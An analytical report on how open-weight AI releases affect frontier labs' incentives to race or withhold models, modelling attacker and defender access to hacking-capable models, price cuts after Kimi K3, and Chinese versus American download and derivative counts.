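Here π is the laboratory's profit, *J* is the total harm the policy causes, and χ is the share of that harm the laboratory takes into account. A larger lead can make safety cheaper, but the laboratory must also give enough weight to the harm. Suppose waiting would cost it $1 billion in profit and prevent $5 billion in harm. If χ is 0.1, the laboratory counts only $0.5 billion of that harm and does not wait. If a larger lead reduced the lost profit to $0.3 billion, it would wait. If χ were 0.01, it would count only $0.05 billion and would not wait even with the larger lead.

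### Whom withholding delays

People outside the leading company also need time. While the strongest hacking models are closed, their developers can limit who uses them, and defenders with access can find and fix flaws. AISI describes the release lag as a window for this work. With a shorter lag, attackers get similar abilities sooner, without the same safeguards.

Commey models who has to wait when a laboratory keeps a dangerous AI model closed. The three groups are sophisticated attackers such as state agencies, less skilled attackers who use whatever is easy to get, and the many organisations that defend computer systems. A sophisticated attacker might steal the weights, distil the model, buy access through a middleman or download a comparable foreign model. A small organisation's security team may have none of these options.

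In the model, each group finds a substitute at a constant rate λ, so the average wait is 1/λ years. Suppose that the model would be equally useful to every group. Publishing it increases a group's expected capability after *t* years by

Δ*C* = *q* exp(−λ*t*)

Here *q* is how useful the model is to the group, and exp(−λ*t*) is the chance that the group would still have no substitute.

If attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.95 a year and defenders at 0.70, publication adds 0.39*q* to the attackers' capability after one year and 0.50*q* to the defenders', so keeping the model closed would hold the defenders back more than the attackers. With rates of 0.2 for attackers and 1.5 for defenders, publication adds 3.7 times as much to the attackers' capability as to the defenders'. Unskilled attackers gain almost the full *q*, because they have hardly any other way to get such a model.

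A laboratory can also give selected defenders the model first and publish it later. This produces a real head start only if the defenders finish protecting their systems before attackers find a substitute and before publication. If defenders deploy their protection at a rate of μ and the window lasts τ years, the chance is

P = μ/(μ + λ) × [1 − exp(−(μ + λ)τ)]

where λ is the attackers' rate. In one of Commey's examples, defenders need two years on average and attackers need three months. A one-year window then succeeds only 11% of the time. Lengthening the window hardly helps, because even an endless one would succeed only one time in nine.

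Other rates change the result a great deal. The table starts with that example, followed by Commey's main set of values. The last two rows keep the defenders' speed from that set but assume that attackers wait, on average, as long as AISI's release lag.

| Defenders' average time | Attackers' average time | Chance that a one-year window succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 3 months | 11% |
| 4.8 months | 12.6 months | 70% |
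| 4.8 months | 7 months | 58% |
| 4.8 months | 4 months | 45% |

Foreign open releases are one of the routes included in λ, so each new one can shorten the window. The model may overestimate this effect because it assumes that a substitute is as likely to appear in the first month as in any later one. If a comparable open-weight model instead arrived after exactly seven months, the chance of success would be 77%, and if it arrived after exactly four, 57%.

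All of Commey's values are illustrative assumptions, and the 11% example shows how a long window can fail but is not a forecast. With the main set of values, the best policy is to give defenders the model first and publish it after 1.72 years. That is close to the two-year maximum the calculation allows, so Commey warns against reading it as a recommendation. When Commey varied 13 values together, each policy was best in some cases. Permanent closure was best in 7.7% of cases with narrow ranges of values and 32.3% with wide ones.

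The speed of defenders matters in practice. In October 2026, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The developers had already published the fixes, but users were still exposed until the updates arrived.

Commey's model begins after a laboratory has built its AI, so it does not show whether a rival's release makes the laboratory train the next one faster. It does suggest that such a release could give the leader less reason to withhold its own model. Once a comparable model is available for download, a hostile state no longer needs the leader's version, so keeping that version closed does little to stop the state and may deprive defenders of a useful tool. Withholding a model would gain the leader time only if the model is still ahead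 of open-weight ones.

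## What free rival models do to the profit from racing

A lead gives a company something to sell as well as time for safety work. But customers won't pay for what they can download free, so a strong open-weight release can cut what the leader earns from its existing models. Whether the leader then speeds up or slows down depends on how much its next model would earn.

### What an upgrade adds

On the forum LessWrong, jessicata (2024), in *How do open AI models affect incentive to race?*, guessed that open models don't intensify the race and may even calm it. The argument uses a simple market in which one company sells a closed model to identical customers. They could all use the best free model instead, so the company can charge only for the extra value of its own. With *n* customers over *m* days, it earns

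*R* = *n m* (*v* − *w*)

Here *v* is what the company's model is worth to a customer per day, and *w* is what the free model is worth. If the free model is better, the company earns nothing.

Suppose the company has 1 million customers and plans for the next 100 days. The free model is worth $10 a day and the company's current model $14. The company could immediately release an upgrade worth $18 a day, but it expects a better free model after 20 days.

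| Value of the free model after day 20 | Earnings from the current model | Earnings from the upgrade | What the upgrade adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 (no new release) | $400 million | $800 million | $400 million |
| $12 | $240 million | $640 million | $400 million |
| $16 | $80 million | $320 million | $240 million |

If the free model rises to $12, the company earns $2 less per customer per day whether or not it upgrades, so the upgrade still adds $400 million. If the free model rises to $16, the current model loses the $4 per customer per day it was earning, but the upgrade earns $6 less, so upgrading adds less profit. Free models therefore reduce the incentive to upgrade only if the company expects them to pass its current model. If the upgrade cost $300 million to train, the company would train it if it expected the free model to stay the same or rise to $12, but not if it expected a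 rise to $16.

Part of this effect comes from the rival's capability and would occur even if its model were closed. Suppose the rival kept its $16 model closed and charged $5 a day. Customers would gain only $11, and the upgrade would still add $400 million. But if the rival cut its price as far as it could to win customers, the company would be no better off than if the model were free. Openness matters most when closed developers would otherwise avoid a price war, because once the weights are public, competing hosts can push the price down towards the cost of running the model.

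jessicata ignored running costs because they tend to be small relative to revenue. They are not small for OpenAI. According to 张 (2026), in *OpenAI的高增长，踩刹车了*, the company's gross margin was 39% in the first quarter of 2026, so providing its services used up most of its revenue. People who download a free model also have to pay for chips. If the two models cost the same to run, the costs cancel out and the result stands.

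### Racing to escape competition

The opposite could also happen, because a company that is level with its rivals earns little and so has a lot to gain from an innovation that puts it ahead. *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) modelled this and compared the results with British companies' patents. It found that innovation first rises as competition increases and then falls. Competition encourages companies that are neck and neck to innovate, but discourages laggards.

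This does not happen in jessicata's calculation because a better free model never reduces earnings from the current model more than earnings from the upgrade. It could if customers capped their spending. Suppose they will never pay more than $5 a day for AI, however good it is.

| Value of the free model after day 20 | What the upgrade adds with no spending limit | What it adds with a $5 limit |
|---|---|---|
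| $10 | $400 million | $100 million |
| $12 | $400 million | $260 million |
| $14 | $400 million | $340 million |
| $16 | $240 million | $180 million |
| $18 | $80 million | $20 million |

With the limit and no new free model, the current model already earns $4 of the possible $5, so the company has little reason to upgrade. If a free model worth $14 is released, the company can no longer sell its current model, but its upgrade is still worth $4 more than the free one, so it has a much stronger reason to upgrade. That incentive shrinks again if the free model gets better.

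Spending limits are realistic for many customers. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), a consultant described a client that accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month. Companies that set AI budgets after such overspending may not pay much more for a better model, although those with very difficult problems might.

Model rankings over time are compatible with an escape from competition. Tunguz charted the scores of the best open and closed models in Chatbot Arena and found that they stayed close for nearly a year after DeepSeek R1's release, before closed models pulled ahead. But Tunguz credits the lead to better architectures and the first models trained on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and closed developers might have used those architectures and chips even without free rivals.

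### Companies that would rather go slowly

A commenter on jessicata's post suggested that free models could force a company to race even if it preferred not to. Suppose the company in the first example needs $200 million over the 100 days to pay its bills, and its managers would give up $500 million to avoid advancing the frontier. With no new free model, they don't upgrade, because the current model pays the bills and the upgrade would add only $400 million. If the free model rises to $16, the current model earns just $80 million, so the managers have to upgrade to pay the bills, even though the upgrade adds less than before. If the free model rises to $18, the company can't pay its bills even with the upgrade.

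jessicata replied that a dislike of advancing the frontier would only scale down the company's gains, without changing the conclusion. The commenter conceded that the objection needs a nonlinearity somewhere, meaning that the company's gains can't simply rise in proportion to its advantage over the free model. The threat of bankruptcy provides one.

Some companies have aims besides profit. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says the company must balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people it affects. A free rival could make that balance harder to keep by reducing the profits that pay for caution. Anthropic could still easily afford caution when it delayed its next model. It had $131 billion on hand even before it went public, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

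### Overconfidence, cheaper training and patient investors

Another commenter pointed out that startup founders tend to be unusually confident that they will succeed. They may be slow to accept that free models have made their plans less profitable, and speed up in the meantime to stay ahead. Suppose the founder in the first example expects the upgrade to be worth $22 a day instead of $18. The upgrade appears to add $800 million if there is no new free model and $640 million if one arrives at $16. Overconfidence makes the founder more eager to race in both cases, but the free model still reduces the incentive if the founder believes it is coming. Founders also need money from investors, who may be less optimistic.

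Free models can also make training cheaper, an effect that jessicata listed but didn't include in the calculation. If the company learned enough from the $16 release to cut the cost of its upgrade from $300 million to $200 million, the upgrade would make $40 million instead of losing $60 million. That is still less than the $100 million it would have made without the release. For laggards, which learn more from a published model, the savings may exceed the lost revenue.

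Another objection is that investors in AI companies are willing to accept losses now for a strong position later. 张 reports that OpenAI had an operating loss of $12.3 billion on revenue of $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and did not expect to break even before 2029 or 2030. A fall in current revenue might therefore have little effect on its plans.

But a strong position is valuable because it leads to later profits, and free models may reduce those too. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* notes that the valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic depend on frontier AI remaining scarce and lucrative. Investors who expect free models to keep up should pay less for a stake in a leading company.

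The reply is weaker if investors expect one breakthrough to be worth far more than today's products. If the upgrade were worth $200 a day to each customer, raising the free model's value from $10 to $16 would cut what the upgrade adds from $18.6 billion to $18.44 billion, a drop of less than 1%. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a bet on this kind of breakthrough. He describes the company's core plan as AI that improves itself, and says Anthropic claims it will lose to rivals without it.

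### Why governments may react differently

The most serious objection in the comments is that governments don't race for profit. In the commenter's example, China's government might decide it is too far behind to catch up and instead spend its money on other protections against a foreign breakthrough. If a foreign developer then publishes a strong model, Chinese researchers could learn enough from it to get close to the frontier, and the government might think it worth spending much more on AI.

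jessicata replied that a lagging company could reason in the same way. The commenter agreed that a published model would help the company train its own, but pointed out that it would also make the company's model less profitable. A government cares much less about lost sales. It may believe that the first country to get far enough ahead of all the others will win, because it could then prevail in military, economic and cultural competition.

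The government's decision can be put in simple terms. Let *V* be the value it places on winning, *p* the chance that a national programme would succeed, and *C* the programme's cost. The programme is worthwhile if

*pV* > *C*

Suppose a government values winning the AI race at $1 trillion and its programme would cost $50 billion. With a 2% chance of success, the programme is worth $20 billion, so the government stays out. If a foreign release raises the chance to 10%, the programme is worth $100 billion and the government joins. The price of AI models does not affect this decision, so the same release could make companies less keen to race and a government keener.

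Openness may also make winning less valuable. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* argues that if rivals can easily steal the winner's weights, the winner's lead won't last, so winning is worth less and losing does less harm. Publishing weights could have the same effect. If it cut the value of winning from $1 trillion to $400 billion, the programme would be worth only $40 billion and the government would stay out. But publication would have this effect only if rivals could get a model close to the winner's. A government that wants to dominate others would keep its best model secret, and a free model several months behind might not prevent it from winning.

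The objection also applies to only some governments. A country with few chips and researchers may have almost no chance of winning even after it downloads a strong model. It may want AI mainly for hospitals, schools and tax offices. For those purposes it is in much the same position as jessicata's customers, because the better the free model is, the less reason it has to pay for its own. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) made a similar distinction in August. It predicted that the United States and China would continue their national security programmes, but argued that they could treat civilian AI as a global public good.

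There is little evidence that any government joined the race because of an open release. Chinese laboratories built on Meta's Llama, but Beijing already had a national AI plan in 2017, six years before Llama. The clearer reaction came in the United States, which was ahead. Goldstein and Salib describe how DeepSeek R1 led to many calls for the US government to make sure the country won the race. They thought international collaboration would be a more rational response. The calls were at least partly a reaction to R1's capability rather than its openness.

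Governments can also restore companies' incentive to race. If free foreign models make it unprofitable to stay ahead, a government that values the lead for security can subsidise its own developers or restrict the foreign models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) reports that the White House has begun to describe Chinese open models in terms of dumping, the sale of goods abroad below cost to damage a competitor's industry. It argues that such a claim needs evidence of underpricing and injury. If trade barriers kept the free models out, domestic companies could charge more again and would regain some of their incentive to race.

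The objection is therefore strongest for countries that are already close to the frontier and expect the winner to dominate. A release can greatly improve such a country's chances of winning, and its government can keep funding AI development when private investors would stop.

### Prices after Kimi K3

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026. Three days later, OpenAI cut the prices of two of its GPT-5.6 models, and in August it temporarily cut the price of the third. VeitB (2026) announced the August cut in *20% price reduction for GPT 5.6 Sol* on OpenAI's developer forum. Another user there listed the old and new prices per million tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

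| Model | Date of cut | Input price | Output price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna, the cheapest | 30 July | $1.00 to $0.20 | $6.00 to $1.20 |
| Terra, the middle model | 30 July | $2.50 to $2.00 | $15.00 to $12.00 |
| Sol, the most capable | 21 August | $5.00 to $4.00 | $30.00 to $20.00 |

This is roughly what we would expect from jessicata's argument. Free models compete most closely with the cheaper closed ones, and OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80%. Businesses were already using free models for routine work. Axios found in July that the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and open-weight. Mozilla's technology chief said cheaper models could cost up to 50 times less for many routine tasks.

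But OpenAI might have cut its prices in July even if Moonshot had kept K3's weights private. *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 costs amid AI price war* (Moyo, 2026) reports that the company had used GPT-5.6 to make its infrastructure more efficient and said the cuts passed on the savings. Closed rivals were cutting prices too. *OpenAI大幅降低两款GPT-5.6模型价格* (iFeng, 2026) notes that Anthropic had just released Claude Opus 5, which performed about as well as its Fable 5 on coding and office work at half the price. Google said its new Gemini 3.6 Flash cost less per task than K3. Customers had also begun to complain about the cost of AI before K3 appeared.

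Prices may also be low because investors are covering part of the cost. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) finds that the lowest prices are below the cost of serving customers, and that private lenders cover the difference. If that funding ran out, prices might rise even if the free models were still available.

### Revenue and investment

The leading American companies' revenue kept growing as free models improved. The research firm Sacra reports Anthropic's quarterly revenue from the company's filing. The first two OpenAI figures come from 张, and the third is based on Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), which puts Anthropic's revenue at 1.7 times OpenAI's.

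| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $5.7 billion |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $6.7 billion |
| Third | $17.0 billion | About $10 billion |

Anthropic's growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, when Kimi K3 appeared. But OpenAI's growth rose from 18% to nearly 50% over the same period. Both companies faced the same free models, so those models cannot easily explain why Anthropic's growth slowed while OpenAI's rose. Mowshowitz links Anthropic's slower growth to users' dislike of several of its models, problems with Fable's data-retention rules and the strength of OpenAI's Astra.

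Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that OpenAI's annualised revenue then stalled at about $50 billion from late September to the end of November, 20% below what the company had hoped for. Insiders mainly blamed the disappointing launch of GPT-6.2. Competition between closed models therefore seems to explain these changes better than competition from free ones.

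Growing revenue doesn't prove that free models have no effect on profit. In jessicata's formula, revenue can rise because a company has more customers even as it earns less from each. If the number of customers doubled while the company's advantage over the free model fell from $4 to $3 a day, its revenue would still rise by 50%. The AI market grew fast enough in 2026 to have hidden such a loss.

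Customers may also stay with closed products for reasons that benchmark scores don't measure. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) estimates that benchmark leads have a half-life of 6 to 12 months but that switching costs last longer. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has 54% of the business market for AI coding and is built into many customers' systems. Suppose such ties add $3 a day to the value of both the current model and the upgrade in the first example. When the free model's value rises to $16, the company's current product is still worth $17, and the upgrade again adds $400 million. Switching costs therefore protect the company's profit, which preserves its incentive to race.

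Investment hasn't clearly slowed either. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. According to 张, OpenAI has promised to buy about $665 billion worth by 2030 and cannot cancel these commitments. Once a company has to pay for the chips, it saves little by not using them to train another model. Even if free models made new investments less attractive, spending might not fall for years.

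Investors can respond faster through new funding. Huxiu reports that OpenAI cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and had raised only about $11 billion by 6 November. But Anthropic raised $81 billion on the stock market later that month, after Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Investors were choosing between closed developers more than abandoning them.

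Some companies that publish free models also want AI spending to grow. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* points out that Nvidia can offer powerful open models cheaply because it mainly wants to sell more chips. Nvidia's models may force Anthropic to lower its prices while the people who run them buy more computing power.

These figures are a poor test of jessicata's main prediction, because free models should weaken a company's incentive to upgrade only when it expects them to pass its current model. On the October index, Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed GPT-6 Astra but not Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 less than four weeks after K3.1 Pro became available, but it was probably developing the model already, so the release is weak evidence that OpenAI was trying to escape competition. Its decisions about what to train next would be better evidence, but they are not public.

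## What download and derivative counts show

Free models can take customers from closed ones, or make one country reliant on another, only if people use them. Developers that publish weights cannot see what people do with their copies, so researchers estimate use from public data on how often people download a model, how many derivatives they build from it, and how much text it processes on services that publish their traffic.

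### How Chinese models overtook American ones

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) contains the most detailed count of open language models, covering about 1,500 released since ChatGPT. It excludes image generators and many specialised models, because small tools such as text classifiers can get many downloads without advancing the technology much.

Most of their data come from Hugging Face, which counts a download whenever a person or program requests a model's files. Up to July 2025, Hugging Face gave them monthly totals for the leading developers, and they removed unusual spikes. Since then they have recorded the totals themselves every day, without removing spikes. The change could exaggerate growth after mid-2025, though it applies to every country's models.

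Lambert and Brand count derivatives using a tag in which the uploader names the parent model. They include a derivative only if it has more than five downloads and its parent is on their list. They exclude copies that people have only repackaged to run on their own computers. They assign each model to the country where its developer is headquartered.

By this count, Chinese models overtook American ones in late July 2025.

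| Cumulative downloads | China | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| By March 2025 | 97 million | 177 million | 65 million |
| By March 2026 | 1.15 billion | 723 million | 163 million |

Derivatives followed the same pattern. Chinese models were the base for 10% of new derivatives in November 2023 and 70% in February 2026, while the European share fell from a peak of 58% to 4%. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, the Chinese share of token traffic to each month's ten most-used open models rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026.

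The Chinese lead in downloads depends on one company. Alibaba's Qwen family accounted for 942 million of the 1.15 billion Chinese downloads. Without it, the Chinese total would be about 208 million, well below the American one. Qwen also accounted for 69% of new derivatives in February 2026, almost the whole Chinese share. In Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, Lambert compares the adoption of newer developers such as Moonshot and Z.ai to a rounding error.

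Chinese developers rank differently on OpenRouter. In January 2026, DeepSeek had 31.1% of the open-model tokens on the platform and the phone maker Xiaomi had 27.2%, nearly all of it from a model released the month before. People download Qwen's many small models, but when they pay a host to run an open model, they often choose a large one from another company.

### Why the totals disagree

Later figures show Qwen's lead growing, but they are hard to reconcile. Hugging Face (2026) reported in March that Chinese models had accounted for 41% of downloads over the past year. In August, Hugging Face counted 2.045 billion Qwen downloads since the start of the year, against 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's, according to China Daily's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026).

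Lambert and Brand's total for Qwen downloads, covering more than two years up to March, was less than half of Hugging Face's. Fast growth explains only part of the difference. Lambert and Brand counted 154 million Qwen downloads in February, and seven and a half months at that rate would give about 1.15 billion. Either downloads sped up greatly after February or Hugging Face included models that Lambert and Brand leave out, and probably both.

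Alibaba's own figure is larger, at more than 3 billion downloads. China Daily describes it as a cumulative total across all platforms, including China's ModelScope, but *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) gives it as the total for the past six months. The two versions imply very different growth rates, so the figure is a poor basis for comparing periods.

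Counts of Qwen derivatives vary just as much. Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 in March, or more than 200,000 if it included every model with a Qwen tag. In August it counted 151,448, while Alibaba claimed more than 300,000. According to a passage from the August report reproduced by Constellation Research, developers were adding 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day. By 30 November, when Reynolds (2026) published the autumn figures in *State of Open Source on Hugging Face*, the total had passed 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026). The increase since August fits a steady pace better than a sudden surge.

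The size of China's lead can depend on how downloads are counted. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) uses Hugging Face's internal records, which count at most one download per user, per model, per day. It covers 851,000 models of all kinds, including image and speech models. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers had 17.1% of downloads and American developers had 15.8%. Unaffiliated individuals had 33.8% and international online groups had 23.8%.

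Many of those individuals and groups compress or adapt other people's models. If someone downloads a compressed copy of Qwen, the credit can go to the person who uploaded the copy or to Alibaba. In the country shares above, such downloads appear to be counted under the uploader's country. Elsewhere in their analysis, Longpre and colleagues trace each derivative to its original model and credit that model's developer.

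The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* draws on the same study but gives China 44.2% and the United States 27.9%. Its table adds up to about 6 billion downloads, while the paper's records contain 2.2 billion over five years, so the larger figures probably come from the study's public dashboard, which uses Hugging Face's raw counts.

| Source | What it counts | Chinese share | American share |
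|---|---|---|---|
| Lambert and Brand | About 1,500 language models, up to March 2026 | 56% | 36% |
| The Decoder | Popular new models of all kinds, probably raw counts | 44.2% | 27.9% |
| Hugging Face | Downloads on the site over the year to March 2026 | 41% | Not stated |
| Longpre and colleagues | New models of all kinds, without same-day repeats | 17.1% | 15.8% |

China is ahead in all the counts that give both shares. The size of its lead depends on the counting method, so a headline percentage means little without a description of what it includes.

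### Downloads without users

Software companies often test their programs automatically, and each test may download a model again. Tests of vLLM, a program that runs language models, have routinely downloaded OPT-125M, an old model that hardly anyone uses for anything else. To limit such distortions, Longpre and colleagues count a download in their main analysis only if the model is less than a year old.

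If a company's tests fetch a small model 50 times a day for 30 days, Hugging Face's public counter rises by 1,500, while the internal records show 30 downloads. A bank that downloads a large model once and uses it to answer a million customers adds one to each total.

Automated downloads inflate the figures for small models most, because these are the cheapest to use in tests. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand track. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had about as many downloads as all the models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai together. Small models also get more downloads because they are cheaper to run, they fit on ordinary computers, and developers release more of them. Hugging Face cites a comparison from Lambert and Brand's ATOM Project that adjusts for the number of releases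 by including only the ten most popular models in each size class. The typical one with 1 to 9 billion parameters had about four times as many downloads as the typical one above 100 billion.

Derivative counts are becoming harder to interpret for a similar reason. In September 2026, software that identified itself as an AI agent created about one in seven new repositories on Hugging Face, according to 凤凰网. A new derivative is therefore no longer good evidence that a person wanted one, although the share of derivatives made by agents may differ from one in seven because repositories also hold datasets and applications.

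### Users without downloads

The counts also leave out a lot of real use. A cloud provider can keep one copy of a model and serve it to thousands of customers. A company can adapt a model on its own servers and never upload the result, so public lists don't include the derivative. Hugging Face's figures exclude downloads from ModelScope.

The House Homeland Security Committee and the House's China committee spent seven months investigating how and why American companies adopt Chinese models. They obtained documents or briefings from three companies that have done so: Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which develops the coding tool Cursor. The committees concluded that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy, but that much of this use is hard to track.

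Download counts can miss people who use a model through another company's product, such as Cursor. Its maker, Anysphere, built the Composer model by fine-tuning a large Chinese model, according to Interconnects. Programmers who use Composer send requests to Anysphere and don't need to visit Hugging Face, so the original model may gain only a few downloads, however many programmers use Composer. Airbnb and DoorDash customers are even less visible in the public counts, because they want a room or a meal and may not know that a model is involved.

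Three companies are too few to show how common this is. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) includes a broader survey, in which 79% of developers used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. But open models ended up in a finished product or service 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, so some downloads come from developers who try a model but don't put it in a product. The survey results don't separate Chinese models from others.

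Token counts come closer than download counts to measuring use, but they are available only for platforms that publish them. In August 2026, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter were open-weight, and Chinese developers had built seven of those eight. Longpre and colleagues considered using OpenRouter's data but decided against it because its users are a limited group and its figures overrepresent models that are hard to access elsewhere. The data also omits companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

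Other figures suggest a smaller role for open models. 龙's *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国* reports that they handled nearly a third of AI requests on the web platform Vercel in June 2026. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites a Mozilla estimate that open models process 20% of tokens but earn 4% of revenue. At those shares, they would earn about a sixth as much per token as closed models. Chinese models can therefore dominate the open market while American companies still earn most AI revenue.

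### American models that do well for their size

Raw totals favour small models and models that have been available for a long time. Lambert and Brand correct for this with a Relative Adoption Metric:

RAM = *D*/*C*

Here *D* is the number of downloads a model has a given number of days after release, and *C* is the number the tenth-ranked model in its size class had at the same age. A score above 1 means the model is doing better than that benchmark.

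OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 20.3 after 180 days, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super scored 11.0 after 60. DeepSeek V3.2 and Z.ai's GLM 4.7 stayed below 1. Lambert and Brand take this as a sign that the American models are relatively popular.

The choice of size classes accounts for some of that result, as scores after 90 days show.

| Model | Size class (parameters) | Downloads after 90 days | RAM |
|---|---|---|---|
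| gpt-oss-120b | 100 to 250 billion | 10.3 million | 21.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Over 250 billion | 10.4 million | 9.6 |
| GLM-5 | Over 250 billion | 8.1 million | 7.4 |
| GLM 4.7 | Over 250 billion | 0.69 million | 0.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Over 250 billion | 0.65 million | 0.6 |

Kimi K2.5 had slightly more downloads than gpt-oss-120b but less than half its score, because the benchmark for Kimi's size class is more than twice as high. OpenAI chose a size with few popular rivals. gpt-oss-120b is still a success, since many users want a capable model that doesn't need many chips, and it shows that Qwen does not lead at every size.

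Early scores can also be misleading. By 23 May 2026, DeepSeek V3.2 had 16 million downloads in the same dataset, about 25 times its count at 90 days. The increase could have come from new users or from a few automated systems.

### Popularity and closeness to the frontier

Download counts measure how widely a model has spread, but they are weak evidence of how close its developer is to the frontier. The most-downloaded model on Lambert and Brand's lists in May 2026 was Qwen3-VL-2B, with 207 million downloads. Kimi K3 has about 1,400 times as many parameters. Wide use of such a small model gives a leading company no reason to hurry its next frontier model.

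Cumulative totals also stay high after use declines. Meta's Llama family still ranked second to Qwen in March 2026, with 476 million downloads, but its share of open-model tokens on OpenRouter had fallen from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August 2025.

A large lead in downloads can reflect only a small lead in quality, because users can easily switch to the best free model. Lambert and Brand found that the best Chinese open models had outperformed the best American ones since late 2024, but by less than their lead in use would suggest.

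A derivative could become a new contender, but derivative counts don't show how many are likely to. About half of all the models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 downloads, and the derivatives that could affect the race come from well-funded companies that start with very large models. Until August 2026, those companies had few American models of that size to choose from. China Daily reports that the largest open models from Chinese laboratories had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion parameters, depending on the month, whereas the largest American ones stayed below 130 billion in most months. This helps explain why Anysphere chose a Chinese base for Composer. A list of derivatives built by such companies would help show whether open releases create contenders, but the companies often keep this work private.

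### Whether reliance gives both sides a stake in calm

The spread of Chinese models could still affect the race by changing what each side stands to lose. American companies that build products on Qwen or Kimi benefit from continued releases and would suffer if the US government banned the models. Alibaba benefits when foreign developers become its cloud customers. Both would have a reason to press their governments for stable relations. Researchers also have a stake. In the latest editions of three leading AI conferences, papers that used only open-weight models outnumbered those that used only closed ones by three to one, according to 凤凰网.

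However, published weights create a weaker tie than most trade because they keep working after relations break down. Suppose an American company saves $10 million a year by using a Chinese model. If Beijing stopped new releases, the company could keep using its copy, though its saving might shrink to $7 million in the first year as the model aged. If Washington banned the model, the company would lose the full $10 million and have to pay for a replacement. So it would have more reason to resist restrictions from its own government than to fear a cut-off by China. This reliance might restrain Washington without giving Beijing much leverage.

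The supplier may also have little at stake. A developer earns nothing from most downloads, and open models bring in little revenue relative to how much they are used. That could change if more Chinese developers follow Moonshot and Alibaba in asking large hosting companies for separate agreements or a share of revenue.

It is also unclear how much the two countries rely on each other's models. The published shares are based on the developer's country, not the user's. Hugging Face finds that a model's use is typically highest in the region that produced it. If many of Qwen's downloads come from China, its global total overstates American reliance on it. Users who can easily switch models also have little at stake, and activity around an open model lasts only about six weeks on average.

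### A second contest, over whose models the world uses

Reliance can also make a government more anxious. The House committee chairmen compare Chinese models to the telecoms equipment that Huawei and ZTE sold cheaply to American carriers. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment. The chairmen argue that models are harder to trace, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. They cite researchers at a Chinese state academy who described a strategy of cheap technology exports and "high-stickiness ecosystem binding." On this view, each new American user of Qwen is a reason to compete harder, and the committees recommend building an American alternative.

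People now use download figures to compare the United States and China. Rai describes them as one measure of influence in the two countries' AI race. In *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot*, a report in China's state-run Global Times, Zhang (2026) presents Qwen's total as a success despite American export controls. Lambert and Brand aren't neutral either, since their data grew out of the ATOM Project, which argues for more investment in American open models.

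Rai reports that Meta and Nvidia released open models in the weeks before Hugging Face's August report, as competition for developers intensified. South Korea named five national champions in 2025 to build competitive models. It may have wanted to avoid relying on closed American services as much as on Chinese weights, so its programme is not clearly a response to open-weight releases.

Competition for users does not necessarily speed up work at the frontier. A company can win users with a small model, a permissive licence and good documentation, and engineers who work on those have less time for the next frontier system. But users move quickly to better models, and Hugging Face observes that developers lose ground if they don't update often. This rewards frequent releases, which leave less time to test each one. The pressure mainly affects developers of open models, who cannot recall a faulty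 release.

Public statements so far are more consistent with a contest than with a shared interest in calm. They are weak evidence because politicians and state newspapers have reason to describe market share as a victory or a threat, whatever the companies want. Mozilla notes that Washington debated banning open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Companies that rely on Chinese models may have helped prevent a ban, which would support the idea of a shared interest, but the decision alone does not show why officials made it.

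### Data that would tell the two apart

Both effects can operate at once, with companies wanting calm while governments compete. Better data would show which is stronger.

| Evidence | If reliance has a calming effect | If it opens a contest over adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | Companies that use a rival's models oppose restrictions, and officials give way | Officials impose restrictions despite the cost to those companies |
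| Public money | Spending stays steady as a rival's models spread | Funding for domestic open models rises |
| Release schedules | A rival's popularity has no effect | Developers release open models sooner and test them for less time |
| Deals with other countries | Buyers choose models by price and quality | Governments tie their own country's models to aid or trade |

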